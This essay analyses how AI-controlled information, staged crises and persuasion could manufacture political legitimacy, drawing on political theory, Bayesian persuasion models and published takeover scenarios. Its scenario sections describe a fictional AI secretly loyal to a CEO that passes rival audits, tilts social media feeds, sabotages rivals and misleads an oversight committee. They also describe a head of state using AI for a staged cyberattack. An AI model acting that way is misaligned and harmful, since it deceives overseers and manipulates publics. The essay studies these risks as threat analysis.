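# How AI-shaped events and narratives could manufacture political legitimacy

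## Political legitimacy and what it would mean to manufacture it

Political legitimacy is people's belief that their ruler has the right to rule. A government can survive without it by using fear and payment to secure obedience, but coercion is expensive, and such a government can fall very quickly once people doubt its will to use force. Manufacturing legitimacy would mean producing this belief deliberately. Someone would control what people learn, or some of what happens to them, in order to promote a figure chosen in advance until the public accepts that figure as its rightful ruler. No complete case is on record, but parts of the process are old, and AI systems that write, rank and recommend what people read might make those parts easier to combine.

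Philosophers also use "legitimacy" in a moral sense. A ruler has normative legitimacy if they really have the right to rule, whatever the ruled may think. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) distinguishes this from the descriptive concept. The distinction matters when legitimacy is manufactured, because everybody might believe in a right that the ruler does not have.

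### Belief and its grounds

The standard account of legitimacy as belief comes from the German sociologist Max Weber (1922), in *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. People obey out of habit, affection or material advantage, but Weber thought that even together these motives were an unreliable basis for a system of rule. He argued that people normally also believe the system is legitimate, and that every system of authority tries to cultivate this belief. He distinguished three grounds for it. People may think that a ruler holds office under valid laws, that tradition sanctifies the ruler's position, or that the ruler has exceptional personal qualities, which Weber called charisma.

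Charisma matters most to someone trying to manufacture legitimacy. It depends on recognition by followers, which a leader secures through a "sign" or proof, originally a miracle. Weber did not require the proof to be sound. He included Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, among his examples while allowing that Smith may have been a sophisticated swindler. But he thought a leader had to keep providing proof. A leader who goes a long time without success, and above all one who fails to benefit the followers, will probably lose them. In China, floods and droughts could oblige an emperor to do public penance or even abdicate. So a staged success could serve as a sign, but on Weber's account a single sign would not sustain a leader's legitimacy for very long.

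David Beetham (1991), in *The Legitimation of Power*, called Weber's influence on this subject "an almost unqualified disaster". If legitimacy is only belief, he argued, social scientists end up treating it as the product of a good publicity campaign, and they would have to explain the collapse of Eastern European communism in 1989 as poor public relations. His alternative has three conditions. Power is legitimate to the extent that:

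- the powerful acquire and exercise it according to established rules;
- beliefs that rulers and ruled share can justify those rules;
- the ruled express consent through some recognised action, such as voting or swearing an oath.

Each condition can fail in its own way and to different degrees. Beetham calls it illegitimacy when someone takes power by breaking the rules, a legitimacy deficit when the rules no longer fit the society's beliefs, and delegitimation when people openly refuse consent.

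Beliefs still matter in this scheme as the standard against which an observer measures a system of power. Beetham's example is the British electoral system. British society thinks elections should represent voters, but the results had drifted further and further from the parties' shares of the vote. He held that this weakened the legitimacy of British governments before the public acknowledged any problem. A pollster who asked people whether their government was legitimate would have missed it. Under Beetham's conditions, a ruler's legitimacy can therefore be damaged while everyone still accepts the ruler, which Weber's definition does not allow. The conditions are not a full moral theory, because Beetham judges each society by its own beliefs and conventions and leaves universal principles to philosophers.

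### Popularity is something else

Popularity is approval of a leader at a given moment, and it is separate from legitimacy. Crowds may cheer a general after a coup without making his rule legitimate, and prime ministers often become unpopular by their third year but remain legitimate.

The usual way to separate popularity from legitimacy is the distinction between specific and diffuse support, which the political scientist David Easton (1975) defended against a decade of critics in *A Re-assessment of the Concept of Political Support*. Katz Wisel and Levin (2017), in *Varieties of Political Support in Emerging Democracies*, define specific support as people's evaluations of leaders and institutions, and diffuse support as their adherence to the basic principles of the regime. Popularity belongs under specific support, and Easton counted belief in legitimacy as a form of diffuse support. *Dynamics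 of Political Support-Alienation* and most later work keep his vocabulary. Weatherford (1987) concluded from the distinction that a government about to lose an ordinary election has a popularity problem and clearly not a legitimacy problem.

A crisis first affects a leader's popularity, often through the rally effect, a short-term rise that a person who secretly arranged a crisis would presumably be hoping for. Whether such a gain can turn into diffuse support is less clear. Katz Wisel and Levin note that scholars traditionally assumed the two kinds of support had different causes and moved largely independently. But *Dynamics of Political Support-Alienation* used a survey that questioned West Germans twice between 1974 and 1976, and it found that attitudes to the political system did respond to how satisfied people were with its performance. Easton saw a risk that diffuse support could be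 lost in a similar way, and during the fallout from Watergate he wondered whether Americans were moving from distrust of one president to distrust of all presidents. The German result makes it plausible that real or apparent competence in a crisis can eventually build diffuse support. However, it comes from one stable democracy over two years, and a chosen figure might need that support much sooner.

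An easier route may be to win office in an established democracy. The office brings diffuse support with it, because many people who voted for the loser still accept that the winner has the right to govern. A manufactured candidate would then need only enough specific support to win once, and could rely on people's acceptance of the constitution for the rest.

### An honest count after a staged crisis

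Suppose someone secretly causes a wave of power cuts a month before an election. This is a staged crisis, a real event that somebody secretly arranges to benefit from the response, as opposed to a fabricated event, which never happened. One candidate, who is well prepared, handles the power cuts impressively. Voters choose that candidate, officials count the votes honestly, and nobody discovers that the power cuts were staged. Is the winner legitimate?

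Under Weber's definition, yes. People believe that the winner holds office under valid law, and some of them also regard the handling of the crisis as proof of unusual gifts. The fraud behind the proof makes no difference while the belief lasts. If the secret came out, the answer would depend on how many people went on believing. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher, would probably have reached a similar verdict by another road. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents him, a sovereign is legitimate for as long as the sovereign protects the citizens, and it does not matter whether they agreed to the arrangement freely or submitted to a threat. (A protector whose backers caused the danger is admittedly an awkward case for Hobbes.)

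Applying Beetham's conditions gives a mixed result. Voters expressed consent, and he is explicit that a vote binds and legitimates whatever the voter's motive, but he had self-interest in mind, and deceived voters are in a different position. If the candidate took part in a criminal plot, one can say that the candidate acquired power in breach of the law, but a candidate who benefited unknowingly broke no rule. Justification is the difficult condition. Beetham requires rules of power to select people with the qualities that the office needs, and the plotters falsified the evidence by which voters judged those qualities. By analogy with his British example, there would be a legitimacy deficit from election day, before anyone noticed it. One could reply that his condition concerns the rules rather than any single result, and that one corrupted contest does not show elections to be a bad way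 of choosing rulers. This reply has some force, but less if the trick can be repeated at every election.

The most direct reason for answering no is the "critical theory principle" in the philosopher Bernard Williams's *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005). It holds that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if that acceptance was produced by the coercive power being justified. If the sitting government caused the power cuts to install its preferred successor, the principle applies almost word for word. It fits less well if a private company caused them, because the company does not yet command the state and relied more on deception than coercion. Williams admitted that it is hard to decide what "produced by" means, since everyone's political convictions have obscure causes. Aytac (2022), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, adds that the principle is in tension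 with Williams's own method of deriving political norms from practices inherent in political life. A staged crisis is at least easier to judge than a lifetime of indoctrination, because it involves a particular secret and one can ask how people would have voted had they known it.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by relying on their own judgement. On this view, the power cuts are irrelevant in themselves because legitimacy depends on how the winner governs. But they do remove the main evidence that the winner would govern well.

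AI developers have to take some position on what makes power legitimate. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values that Anthropic wants its AI model Claude to have. It tells Claude to refuse to "help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even at Anthropic's own request (quoted in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, *California Law Review*). Under Weber's definition, that instruction would be nearly useless against a skilful plot, because a plot that convinced everybody would be legitimate. Such an instruction needs a normative standard, or at least something like Beetham's conditions.

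### From control to acceptance

The controller is the person, organisation or AI system that shapes information or events and chooses the figure to be raised. For a controller to succeed, five things have to happen in order:

1. The controller gains control of information, of events, or of both.
2. The chosen figure comes to appear able.
3. That appearance brings public support.
4. The support brings office.
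5. The public accepts the figure as its rightful ruler.

Control of information need not involve lies. A controller could flatter one candidate by framing a real crisis, that is, by presenting the same facts so that one aspect or interpretation stands out. The step from appearance to support can fail because voters ignore the message, or because they admire the candidate's competence but still vote for their usual party. The step from support to office depends heavily on the political system. In a hybrid regime, a state that holds real elections on terms tilted heavily towards those in power, an incumbent's favourite needs less genuine support than an outsider would need elsewhere. Acceptance is the hardest step to observe. Researchers can ask about it in surveys, but by Beetham's argument the answers may conceal an existing deficit in legitimacy.

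Success at one step is weak evidence that the next will succeed. As an illustration, if a controller already had control and each of the four remaining steps worked 80% of the time when the one before it had worked, the whole sequence would succeed about 41% of the time. An experiment in which a message shifts opinions tests only one of these steps.

Three kinds of controller would start from different positions. A government already has offices, police and often broadcasters, and its usual problem would be succession or a leader whose support is fading. A company, or the person who heads it, might control a platform or an AI model that millions of people consult, but has no lawful claim to rule. An AI system acting for itself, as in several published scenarios, would be even worse placed in one respect, because election laws are written for human candidates.

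A company or an AI system would therefore probably need a front figure, someone who holds office while another actor makes the main decisions. Governments and retiring leaders can use one too. A front figure makes it harder to determine what the public has accepted. Under Weber's definition, the public's belief in legitimacy attaches to the person they can see, and the controller benefits from that belief even though it is about someone else. Beetham's consent condition is stricter because it requires people to consent to the particular power relation they are in. Voters who chose the front figure have not consented to the controller, because they did not know there was one.

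### Could a far more capable system rule openly?

An AI system might in theory hold authority in its own name, without a figurehead. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Tony Rost, 2026) examines a deliberately mild version of this, in which a system far more capable than any human institution governs only a limited domain, such as verifying treaties. Human institutions can override or dissolve the system, and they must reauthorise it at intervals. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to carry out its mandate.

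Rost applies six tests: legitimacy in the normative sense, accountability, whether people can correct or shut down the system, freedom from domination, limits on its scope, and resilience if it fails. He finds structural failures on four. Two seem fixable through better design, since several systems that check one another could reduce the danger of relying on a single one, and independent courts could enforce the limits of the mandate. He thinks the other two need new political theory. One is that citizens cannot assess the reasons for a decision if human minds cannot follow them. The other is that people who cannot effectively contest a ruler's actions remain under domination, however kind the ruler is.

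Rost separates two reasons a system's reasoning can be hard to follow: opacity, where people lack the tools to inspect the system, and incomprehensibility, where they could inspect everything and still not understand it. His example of opacity alone is COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate the risk of reoffending, whose developer kept its workings a trade secret. He concedes that if advanced AI turns out to be only opaque, the failure of legitimacy becomes an engineering problem.

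Raz's view lets people judge an authority by its record without following its reasoning. Rost thinks this is the most promising way round the problem but doubts that it would work if the system were far more capable than the people judging it. The system's actions would change the conditions anyone could compare its record against, and it could anticipate and shape the measures people used to judge it. The voters in the power-cut case face a smaller version of this problem, because the candidate's backers arranged the test that the candidate passed.

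One objection is that Rost took his tests from democratic theory, so a ruler beyond human understanding was bound to fail them. He answers that the same tests give varied results for existing institutions; central banks, for instance, largely pass the accountability test. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but not that they are fair to a ruler of a different kind. His conclusion also concerns only normative legitimacy. He does not argue that people would refuse to believe such a ruler was legitimate, and on Weber's definition their belief would be enough to make it so.

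## Scenarios in which AI raises a chosen leader

No recorded AI plot has progressed from gaining control to winning acceptance, so every complete account is fictional. The most detailed is *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, which Alex Kastner wrote in 2025 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. It uses the setting of *AI 2027*, an earlier scenario by the group in which a fictional American company called OpenBrain builds increasingly capable AI systems.

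### A company head behind the president

By 2028 in the story, OpenBrain has a system called Agent-5 that is far better than any human at politics. Officials believe they share control of it with the company, but it is secretly loyal to OpenBrain's CEO.

Agent-5 first helps him get rid of competitors by persuading the government to pool the country's AI computing power in a single project to stay ahead of China. The heads of the rival companies distrust him and insist on testing Agent-5 with their own AIs. It passes. Because the rivals really are envious, their remaining complaints sound even more like envy and conspiracy theory to officials.

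Agent-5 then builds up the CEO's reputation. It advises him on his appearance, writes his speeches and tells him what to post. It does the same for every ambitious person who asks, but he and his allies get better work, and it occasionally sabotages his rivals at decisive moments. It also runs or writes the algorithms for most social media sites, and it gives favorable stories about him slightly more reach and unfavorable ones slightly less. People come to see him as the most competent and visionary figure around, and a personality cult starts to grow.

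In 2028 Americans elect as president one of the CEO's close allies, who had served in the outgoing administration, and the new president makes the CEO a special adviser. The CEO, who does not run for office himself, gradually replaces the other advisers with his own people. Chinese diplomats start negotiating with him first, and the summit between the two presidents becomes a ceremony. Kastner compares him to a shogun who rules while a powerless emperor keeps the throne.

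The public learns of the CEO's power gradually, on a schedule that Agent-5 designs to minimise outcry. The president mishandles a crisis, and the CEO steps in and resolves it at the last moment. Congress passes a disastrous law, then backs down at his urging. People treat his dominance as a joke at first, then as a meme, and eventually accept it as a fact. The president and Congress might remain indefinitely as beloved figureheads, or the CEO might tire of the pretence and take formal power too.

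The president is the front figure in this story, but the CEO is also famous and admired, and only whom the AI works for is secret. The rescues serve as Weber's signs, and because there are several, they also meet his condition that a leader must keep supplying proof. Kastner does not say whether Agent-5 causes the crises. It might not have to. If the president also relies on its advice, bad advice would be enough to turn an ordinary emergency into an opportunity for the CEO. That would fall between a real crisis and a staged one, and it would be very hard to prove.

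The election is the least developed part of the scenario. Kastner gives the victory one sentence and does not explain how admiration for the CEO becomes votes for his friend. The timing is also tight, since Agent-5 only begins to spread through the economy and government in late 2028 and Americans vote that November. Once elected, the friend would still have the legal power to dismiss the CEO, and figureheads in real regimes have not always stayed obedient. In a footnote, Kastner sketches a route without an election, inspired by Gerald Ford's rise to the presidency in 1974. Agent-5 finds or fabricates a scandal that makes the vice president resign, the president nominates the CEO as the replacement, and then somebody gets rid of the president.

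### What the story has to assume

The first two of the AI Futures Project's four assumptions are that developers have learned to give AI systems the goals they intend, and that people either cannot reliably check which goals a system has or do not check. The group admits that these assumptions are in tension. If people cannot tell which goals an AI has, the CEO cannot be sure that it aims to help him. From outside, a CEO with a loyal AI would look basically identical to a CEO who is unknowingly the front for an AI that is in control and using him until it no longer needs him.

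The third assumption is that one company and one country are far ahead of everyone else. If three companies had comparable systems, the CEO's opponents could get speeches as good as his, and platforms that used another company's AI might not favour him. Rival systems would also have a better chance of exposing Agent-5. The last assumption is that the CEO wants power and takes the opportunity, and Kastner leaves readers to decide how doubtful that is.

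### Would subtle favouritism be enough?

In the comments on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a sceptic understood the plan as slight sabotage and a media bias too small to be noticed. The sceptic doubted, with low confidence, that this could improve the CEO's chances by more than "a Bayes factor of 10". That would multiply the odds by 10, raising a 1% chance of ruling to about 9%, or a 0.1% chance to about 1%. The sceptic thought the CEO's initial chance was so low that he would probably still fail.

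The sceptic compared Agent-5 to TikTok, which a few years ago could have tilted its feed about as much as Agent-5 does. The sceptic did not think TikTok could ever have put a candidate friendly to the Chinese Communist Party in power, even one who started from a position as strong as the CEO's. Many people are competing hard for power at any time, and the losers would probably notice a massive shift in the balance. The AI would then have to manipulate people fairly openly and discredit anyone who complained, whereas in the story it works quietly.

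Kastner replied that a superintelligent campaign could act across the internet and tailor each nudge to the recipient's emotional triggers. The CEO could also take credit for the benefits that Agent-5 seemed to bring, some real and some illusory. And he starts out with power and prestige, so he might have risen at least part of the way through luck and political skill. Kastner tentatively thought that even an AI no better than the best human politicians would have a good chance if it knew what everyone involved wanted and could coordinate its influence on all of them. Another commenter made a similar point by analogy, saying that a single robot would need to be vastly superhuman to defeat the US army, but a million robots that were merely expert fighters could probably do it.

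The sceptic became less doubtful on learning that Agent-5 is "wildly superhuman" at politics on the scale used in *AI 2027*, and put such a system's chance of success above 50%. This makes the scenario more plausible but less informative, because the success of an AI that can achieve almost anything in politics would not show whether tilted feeds and well-timed rescues work. For an AI with more ordinary abilities, the TikTok comparison still seems to need a better answer than it got.

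A different commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* thought the story didn't explain how AI could get particular people to do particular things, as opposed to nudging broad categories of people. There is a fair amount of research on nudging broad categories, including experiments that measure how far AI can shift opinions, but the commenter knew of no evidence for steering particular people, except perhaps where blackmail is possible. The story needs both, because a shift of a few points in public opinion can decide a close election, but the president still has to appoint the CEO and let him replace the other advisers, and enough members of Congress have to back down.

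Kastner's remark about knowing what everyone wants comes close to a reply, but it describes the ability without showing that an AI could have it. The scenario itself contains a better reply, in which some members of the committee that oversees OpenBrain consider seizing more power in late 2027, and Agent-4, the predecessor of Agent-5, talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks. An AI that officials already consulted would not have to win over a stranger, and it could influence one official without changing public opinion. But this only works if officials come to rely heavily on one system and keep relying on it even when following its advice means losing power.

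### An elected leader with the same tools

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by the research organisation Forethought, gives the CEO's role to a head of state. Kastner drew heavily on this report, so their similarities are not independent evidence for either. The report is mostly about force, such as autonomous weapons that obey one person, but it also considers backsliding, in which a leader removes the checks on their own power while working within the political system.

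In its example, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency, citing national security, and keeps for himself an AI workforce with superhuman skill in strategy, persuasion and law. His party wins landslides through "perfectly calibrated messaging and targeted influence campaigns". He watches the population and prosecutes opponents selectively. He secretly launches a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, which is blamed on a foreign power, and uses it to justify emergency powers. By the end he has so much influence over public opinion, and so few checks remain, that he can dissolve the legislature without meaningful opposition.

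The cyberattack is a staged crisis that gives an already popular leader legal authority, whereas the power cuts made a candidate look capable. The leader has another advantage over the CEO, because he holds office from the start and needs no front figure.

AI would also help such a leader in ways other than persuasion. Forethought points out that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully. Cheap AI labour would let a leader use these powers against chosen opponents. Replacing civil servants with loyal AI systems would remove people who might refuse an order or report it. Forethought is especially worried about this in bodies that check the executive, such as electoral commissions. A leader who controlled the commission could have it report a false landslide.

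The landslides in the example are an assumption. Forethought says it is unclear how much better than humans AI will be at campaigning, political deal-making and strategy, though it thinks the danger is serious enough to recommend sharing these capabilities widely.

A ruler with these tools might not need legitimacy at all. At present even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, who might stop cooperating. Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI could replace all of them. If so, manufactured legitimacy would be most valuable before that happens, while a ruler still depends on human consent. An earlier version of Kastner's scenario ended in a military coup, but he decided that an AI able to overcome the human military could probably find a less heavy-handed way to take power. He also expected a coup to cause unnecessary turmoil and to require a concocted constitutional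 crisis, perhaps over the 2028 election, as its justification. In the later version, the CEO wins people over because it is less trouble, though he could probably have used force.

### The same ending without a plot

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that governments could end up like Kastner's president, holding office while the real decisions happen elsewhere, without anyone planning it. They think states serve their citizens partly because they need them. Citizens have visible control through elections, but governments also depend on them to pay taxes, run offices and serve in the army and police, where people can refuse orders. The researchers expect competition between companies and between states to push both to give this work to AI, which would weaken that dependence. They point to states that live on oil revenue, which can already be less responsive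 to their citizens because they don't need to tax them.

Elections might continue, and politicians would still formally make the decisions, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Citizens would find it harder to understand or criticise what their government did. Protest would lose much of its force against a state that could predict it and no longer needed the protesters' cooperation. AI could also search for psychological weaknesses faster than people can, and spread more polarising political narratives before societies had learned to resist them.

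This process has no controller and no chosen figure. There is no secret to reveal, so one cannot ask, as in the power-cut case, how people would have voted had they known it. People might go on accepting leaders who no longer made the decisions. This makes a real plot harder to recognise, since a president who defers to an AI on everything would fit both Kastner's story and this one. It could also make a plot easier to carry out, because anyone who gained control of the systems that officials already relied on would acquire those systems' existing influence.

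Kulveit and colleagues argue that regulating AI's influence on culture to prevent such scenarios would make the state the judge of acceptable expression and give it unprecedented power over how citizens understand the world. A government could use that power to install its favoured successor. The paper's argument is weaker where it assumes that AI will outcompete people in almost every role in society, because a state that still needed human taxpayers and soldiers would have to take some notice of them.

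### How likely is any of this?

Writing out a scenario can show that each step could follow from the one before, and it exposes steps that depend on doubtful assumptions, but it cannot show how probable the route is. Detail can mislead readers, because each added detail makes a story easier to picture but less likely to come true exactly as told. The AI Futures Project itself warns against anchoring too heavily on this scenario.

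Members of its team did guess at the broader chance that a CEO uses AI to become dictator, putting it at between 2% and 20% if AI itself does not take over. These estimates cover every way a CEO might do it, including by force, and would be higher if they included small groups. For someone who thinks there is a 30% chance of an AI takeover, the overall chance would be roughly 1.4% to 14%. The tenfold spread within a single team suggests there is little evidence to constrain the guesses.

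For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues questioned 272 specialists about 24 AI risks in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The category closest to manufactured legitimacy was "disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale", which covers the use of AI for mass disinformation, malicious surveillance, or targeted censorship and propaganda to manipulate politics and public opinion. When asked to choose the three risks that most concerned them for the next five years, 22.1% of the experts included it. Only weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%) and the centralisation of power (23.5%) were chosen more often. Choosing at random would have given each risk 12.5%.

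Two categories related to influence at scale ranked among the top five for severity, though influence at scale itself did not. Experts estimated that, without new efforts to reduce the risks, the centralisation of power had an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030, and AI with dangerous capabilities had a 21.5% chance. The latter category includes persuasion and political strategy, but also weapons development and hacking. With practical, cost-effective safeguards, the estimates fell to about 11% and 12%.

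Saeri and colleagues caution that their experts were not trained forecasters, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than good forecasters do. The experts who volunteered may also have been more worried than their colleagues, and they rated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise. The categories are also broad. "Power centralisation" includes the unequal distribution of AI's economic benefits, so an expert could rate it highly without expecting anyone to seize a government.

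The severity scale is particularly hard to apply to a manufactured leader. It classes election interference and widespread misinformation as "minor" harm, the second of five levels. An authoritarian takeover is "severe", and a global collapse of democracy or a lasting authoritarian lock-in is "catastrophic". An expert who imagined Kastner's CEO could reasonably have chosen any of these three levels, depending on how much of the story they had in mind.

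## Formal models of persuasion, staged crises and voter belief

The scenarios assume that someone who controls information can change what people believe about a leader. But voters usually know that politicians and their backers want to look good, and can allow for it. Little asked in *Propaganda and credulity* (2017) why a government would pay to distort information if its audience knows about the lies and adjusts for them. Researchers try to answer this with formal models that specify what people know and how they reason. Most use Bayes' rule, the formula for how much a piece of evidence should change a probability.

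### Persuading voters who know the rule

Kamenica and Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) that manipulation can work even on perfectly rational people who know about it. In their example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict, but the same numbers apply to a controller persuading an electorate.

Suppose voters think there is a 0.3 probability that a figure is competent, and they will support the figure only if that probability reaches 0.5. If they learn nothing more, they withhold support. If the controller commissions a perfectly accurate investigation and publishes the result, the figure wins support 30% of the time. The controller can do better with an investigation that always reports "competent" when the figure is competent and also reports it 3 times in 7 when the figure is not. It reports "competent" 60% of the time, and half of those reports are true. A voter who hears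 such a report therefore puts the probability at exactly 0.5 and supports the figure. The figure wins support twice as often as with the perfectly accurate investigation, even though voters know how the controller designed this one.

Bayes' rule requires only that voters' beliefs, averaged over all the reports they might hear, equal the belief they started with. In the example, belief falls to 0 in 40% of cases and rises to 0.5 in the other 60%, which averages 0.3. The controller gains because the fall to 0 loses no support, since those voters were not going to support the figure anyway. The same requirement limits the gain. With a threshold of 0.5, an investigation's chance of winning support is at most twice the starting belief, so a figure whom voters give a 0.1 chance of being competent can win support at most 20% of the time. A controller who reports "competent" every time gains nothing,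 because the report then carries no information.

Support won in this way is also fragile, because the best design leaves supporters exactly at the threshold, where almost any further bad news would end their support.

The result holds only if the controller commits to an investigation in advance, lets voters see how it works, and publishes whatever it finds. Kamenica and Gentzkow think such commitment is realistic where the law requires disclosure, or where the audience can see the design of a test, as with registered drug trials. It is less realistic in an election campaign, because a controller who learned that the figure was incompetent would want to report "competent" anyway, and voters who expected this would ignore the report. Kamenica and Gentzkow also show that a sender who can commit does at least as well as a sender under any other rules of communication, so 60% is the most a controller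 can achieve with rational voters who hold these beliefs.

AI might make commitment easier. If outsiders could inspect the rules of a ranking algorithm or an AI adviser, they could confirm that it applied the same slant every time. A bias that everyone can check may persuade people who would ignore a politician's promise of honesty. Some evidence suggests that people behave as the theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment, Wu and Ye (2021), in *Competition in Persuasion*, found that single senders chose noisy signals and that receivers followed their suggestions.

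### What voters learn from a staged success

In the power-cut case, voters judge the leader by an event rather than a report, and they do not know that anyone arranged it. Suppose they start with a 0.4 probability that the leader is competent. A competent leader handles a real crisis well with probability 0.8, and an incompetent one with probability 0.3, so half of real crises end well (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5). A success therefore raises voters' belief that the leader is competent to 0.64 (0.32 / 0.5), while a failure lowers it to 0.16 (0.08 / 0.5).

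Now suppose someone stages half of all crises and staged crises always end well. A competent leader then succeeds 90% of the time and an incompetent one 65% of the time. If voters know this, a success raises their belief that the leader is competent only to 0.48 (0.36 out of 0.75). With a threshold of 0.5, one success is no longer enough to win office.

If voters suspect nothing, a success still raises their belief to 0.64, and successes now come 75% of the time. Their average belief rises from 0.4 to 0.52, which could not happen if they understood where the evidence came from. The controller's gain therefore comes from the gap between how often someone stages a crisis and how often voters suspect it.

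In this example, a moderate amount of staging would work even on suspicious voters, but this again requires commitment. If voters knew that 41% of crises were staged, their belief would still just reach 0.5 after a success, and successes would come about 71% of the time. A controller working in secret could always gain by staging a few more crises, and nobody could hold the controller to 41%. Voters who realised this might assume that every crisis was staged, and then they would learn nothing from a success.

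Kastner's CEO performs several rescues, not just one. How much repetition helps depends on what voters suspect:

| What voters think | Belief after one success | Belief after three in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody stages crises | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Each crisis separately has an even chance of being staged | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| There is an even chance that someone stages all of them | 0.48 | 0.495 |
| Someone certainly stages all of them | 0.40 | 0.40 |

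If voters think that one plotter may be behind all the successes, their belief that the leader is competent barely reaches 0.50 after two successes, then falls back towards 0.4 as the successes continue. Even competent leaders fail sometimes, so a long unbroken run of successes starts to look more like a plot than competence.

These figures hold only if a staged crisis never goes wrong. AI could make failure less likely by planning the event and the response together, and it could help hide who was responsible. But if people knew such staging was possible, they would suspect it more often. This would also hurt honest leaders, since a suspicious voter's belief stops at 0.48 even when the crisis was real.

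A controller can gain support through propaganda that only some people believe. In Little's model, some citizens are credulous and do not realise that the government inflates reports of its performance, while the rest know. All of them want to support a government that performs well, but they also want to act as others do. The informed citizens therefore respond to propaganda too, since they expect others to. If a quarter of citizens are completely credulous and everyone gives conformity 75% of the weight and accuracy 25%, the informed citizens respond about 43% as strongly as the credulous ones. If conformity has 95% of the weight, they respond about 83% as strongly.

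This fits rallies and public praise better than a secret ballot, where nobody can see whether a voter conforms. It also produces obedience without belief, which is not legitimacy by Weber's definition. The result depends on people's expectations of how others will behave, which AI could change directly. An AI swarm, meaning many AI-run accounts that coordinate and pass for independent people, could make a figure's supporters look more numerous than they are.

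### Provoking a real crisis

A leader in trouble might instead provoke a real crisis, such as a border clash, without knowing how it will end. Political scientists call this diversionary conflict and treat it as a gamble. A leader who is about to lose office anyway loses little more if the crisis goes badly, and keeps office if it goes well.

With the same numbers as before, a leader whom voters put at 0.4 will lose without a crisis, but a crisis offers an even chance of rising to 0.64 and winning. A leader at 0.6 would win anyway and would risk losing by provoking a crisis, because a failure would lower belief to 0.3. A leader at 0.2 would gain nothing useful, because even a success would raise belief only to 0.4. Only leaders between roughly 0.27 and 0.5 have a reason to provoke a crisis, because they are behind and a success would let them win.

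Provoking a real crisis, unlike staging a success, can work on voters who know what happened. If the outcome was really uncertain, success is evidence of ability no matter who started the crisis. But voters would have to judge the leader on how the crisis was handled and forgive the decision to cause it, which seems unlikely if people died. The leader must also escape most of the consequences of failure. Historical evidence is needed to show whether leaders do provoke crises for this reason.

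A controller may be better placed than a leader to take the gamble, because the figure takes the blame if it fails. A controller with several loyal figures could even avoid deceiving voters about their ability. Suppose voters initially gave each of three figures a 0.4 chance of being able. If the three faced separate real crises, there would be an 87.5% chance that at least one succeeded. Voters would be right to raise their estimate for a figure who succeeded to 0.64, but they would not know whom that person worked for.

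AI forecasting could help a leader choose fights that are easy to win. However, winning a fight that even an incompetent leader would probably win is weak evidence of competence. Voters who knew about the forecast should discount the victory for the same reason they discount a staged one.

### A ruler who must go on looking competent

In *Informational Autocrats*, Guriev and Treisman (2019) try to explain how rulers such as Hugo Chávez in Venezuela and Vladimir Putin in Russia stayed in power with much less violence than the great dictators of the twentieth century, and with real public support for long periods. They argue that such rulers survive because citizens believe, "rationally but incorrectly", that the rulers are competent.

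The model has a ruler, a small informed elite and a much larger public. The ruler may be competent or incompetent. The elite can see which, but the public has to infer it from its own living standards, from state propaganda and from what members of the elite say in independent media. If the public concludes that the ruler is incompetent, it overthrows him.

An incompetent ruler can pay for propaganda, censor the independent media, buy the elite's silence or equip the police to put down a revolt. All of this takes money from public services or citizens' incomes. Lower living standards are a sign of incompetence, so a ruler who spends too much on looking competent reveals his incompetence.

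Guriev and Treisman's *How Modern Dictators Survive* (2015), an early version of the theory, has two stable outcomes, one in which the ruler co-opts the elite and one in which he censors it. Which one occurs depends partly on how members of the elite coordinate, but when both are possible, co-optation always gives the ruler better odds of survival. In the model, censorship and co-optation are substitutes, and each makes propaganda more useful. Unless force is very cheap and effective, the ruler uses it against the public only when everything else has failed, so the public sees violence as a sign that he is weak. An incompetent ruler can last as long as economic shocks are not too large, and his reputation may even grow while living standards fall, since each year he survives counts in his favour.

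In *A theory of informational autocracy* (2020), Guriev and Treisman show that the type of regime depends largely on the size of the informed elite. In their theory, manipulation works better than open violence once this elite is large enough, but gives way to democracy when the elite becomes too large to bribe or censor.

The theory also requires that the public not detect the manipulation. Guriev and Treisman tested this with Gallup polls from more than 120 countries between 2006 and 2017, using a university education as a rough sign of being in the informed elite. Where the press was free, graduates and other citizens gave similar answers about whether the media had a lot of freedom. Where it was heavily censored, other citizens were up to almost 8 percentage points more likely than graduates to think the media were free. Graduates were also less likely than others to approve of their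 leaders in authoritarian states, but more likely to approve of them in established democracies.

The gap in approval remained after the researchers controlled for income, and graduates in authoritarian states were more satisfied with their lives than other people, so lower incomes or general unhappiness do not explain it. But education is an imperfect measure of knowledge. Graduates might dislike an authoritarian ruler because they care more about free speech, without being better judges of his competence.

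AI could undermine the reason propaganda works in this model. A competent ruler can show competence at no cost, whereas an incompetent one has to pay to fake the evidence and sometimes spends the money on something else. A convincing performance is therefore some evidence of ability. If AI made convincing fakes almost free, every ruler would give the same performance, and a rational public would learn nothing from it.

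AI could make it harder or easier for a ruler to silence the informed elite. A system that gave every citizen an expert's assessment of the government would in effect make that elite too large to silence. But if the ruler controlled the system, he would only have to censor its output.

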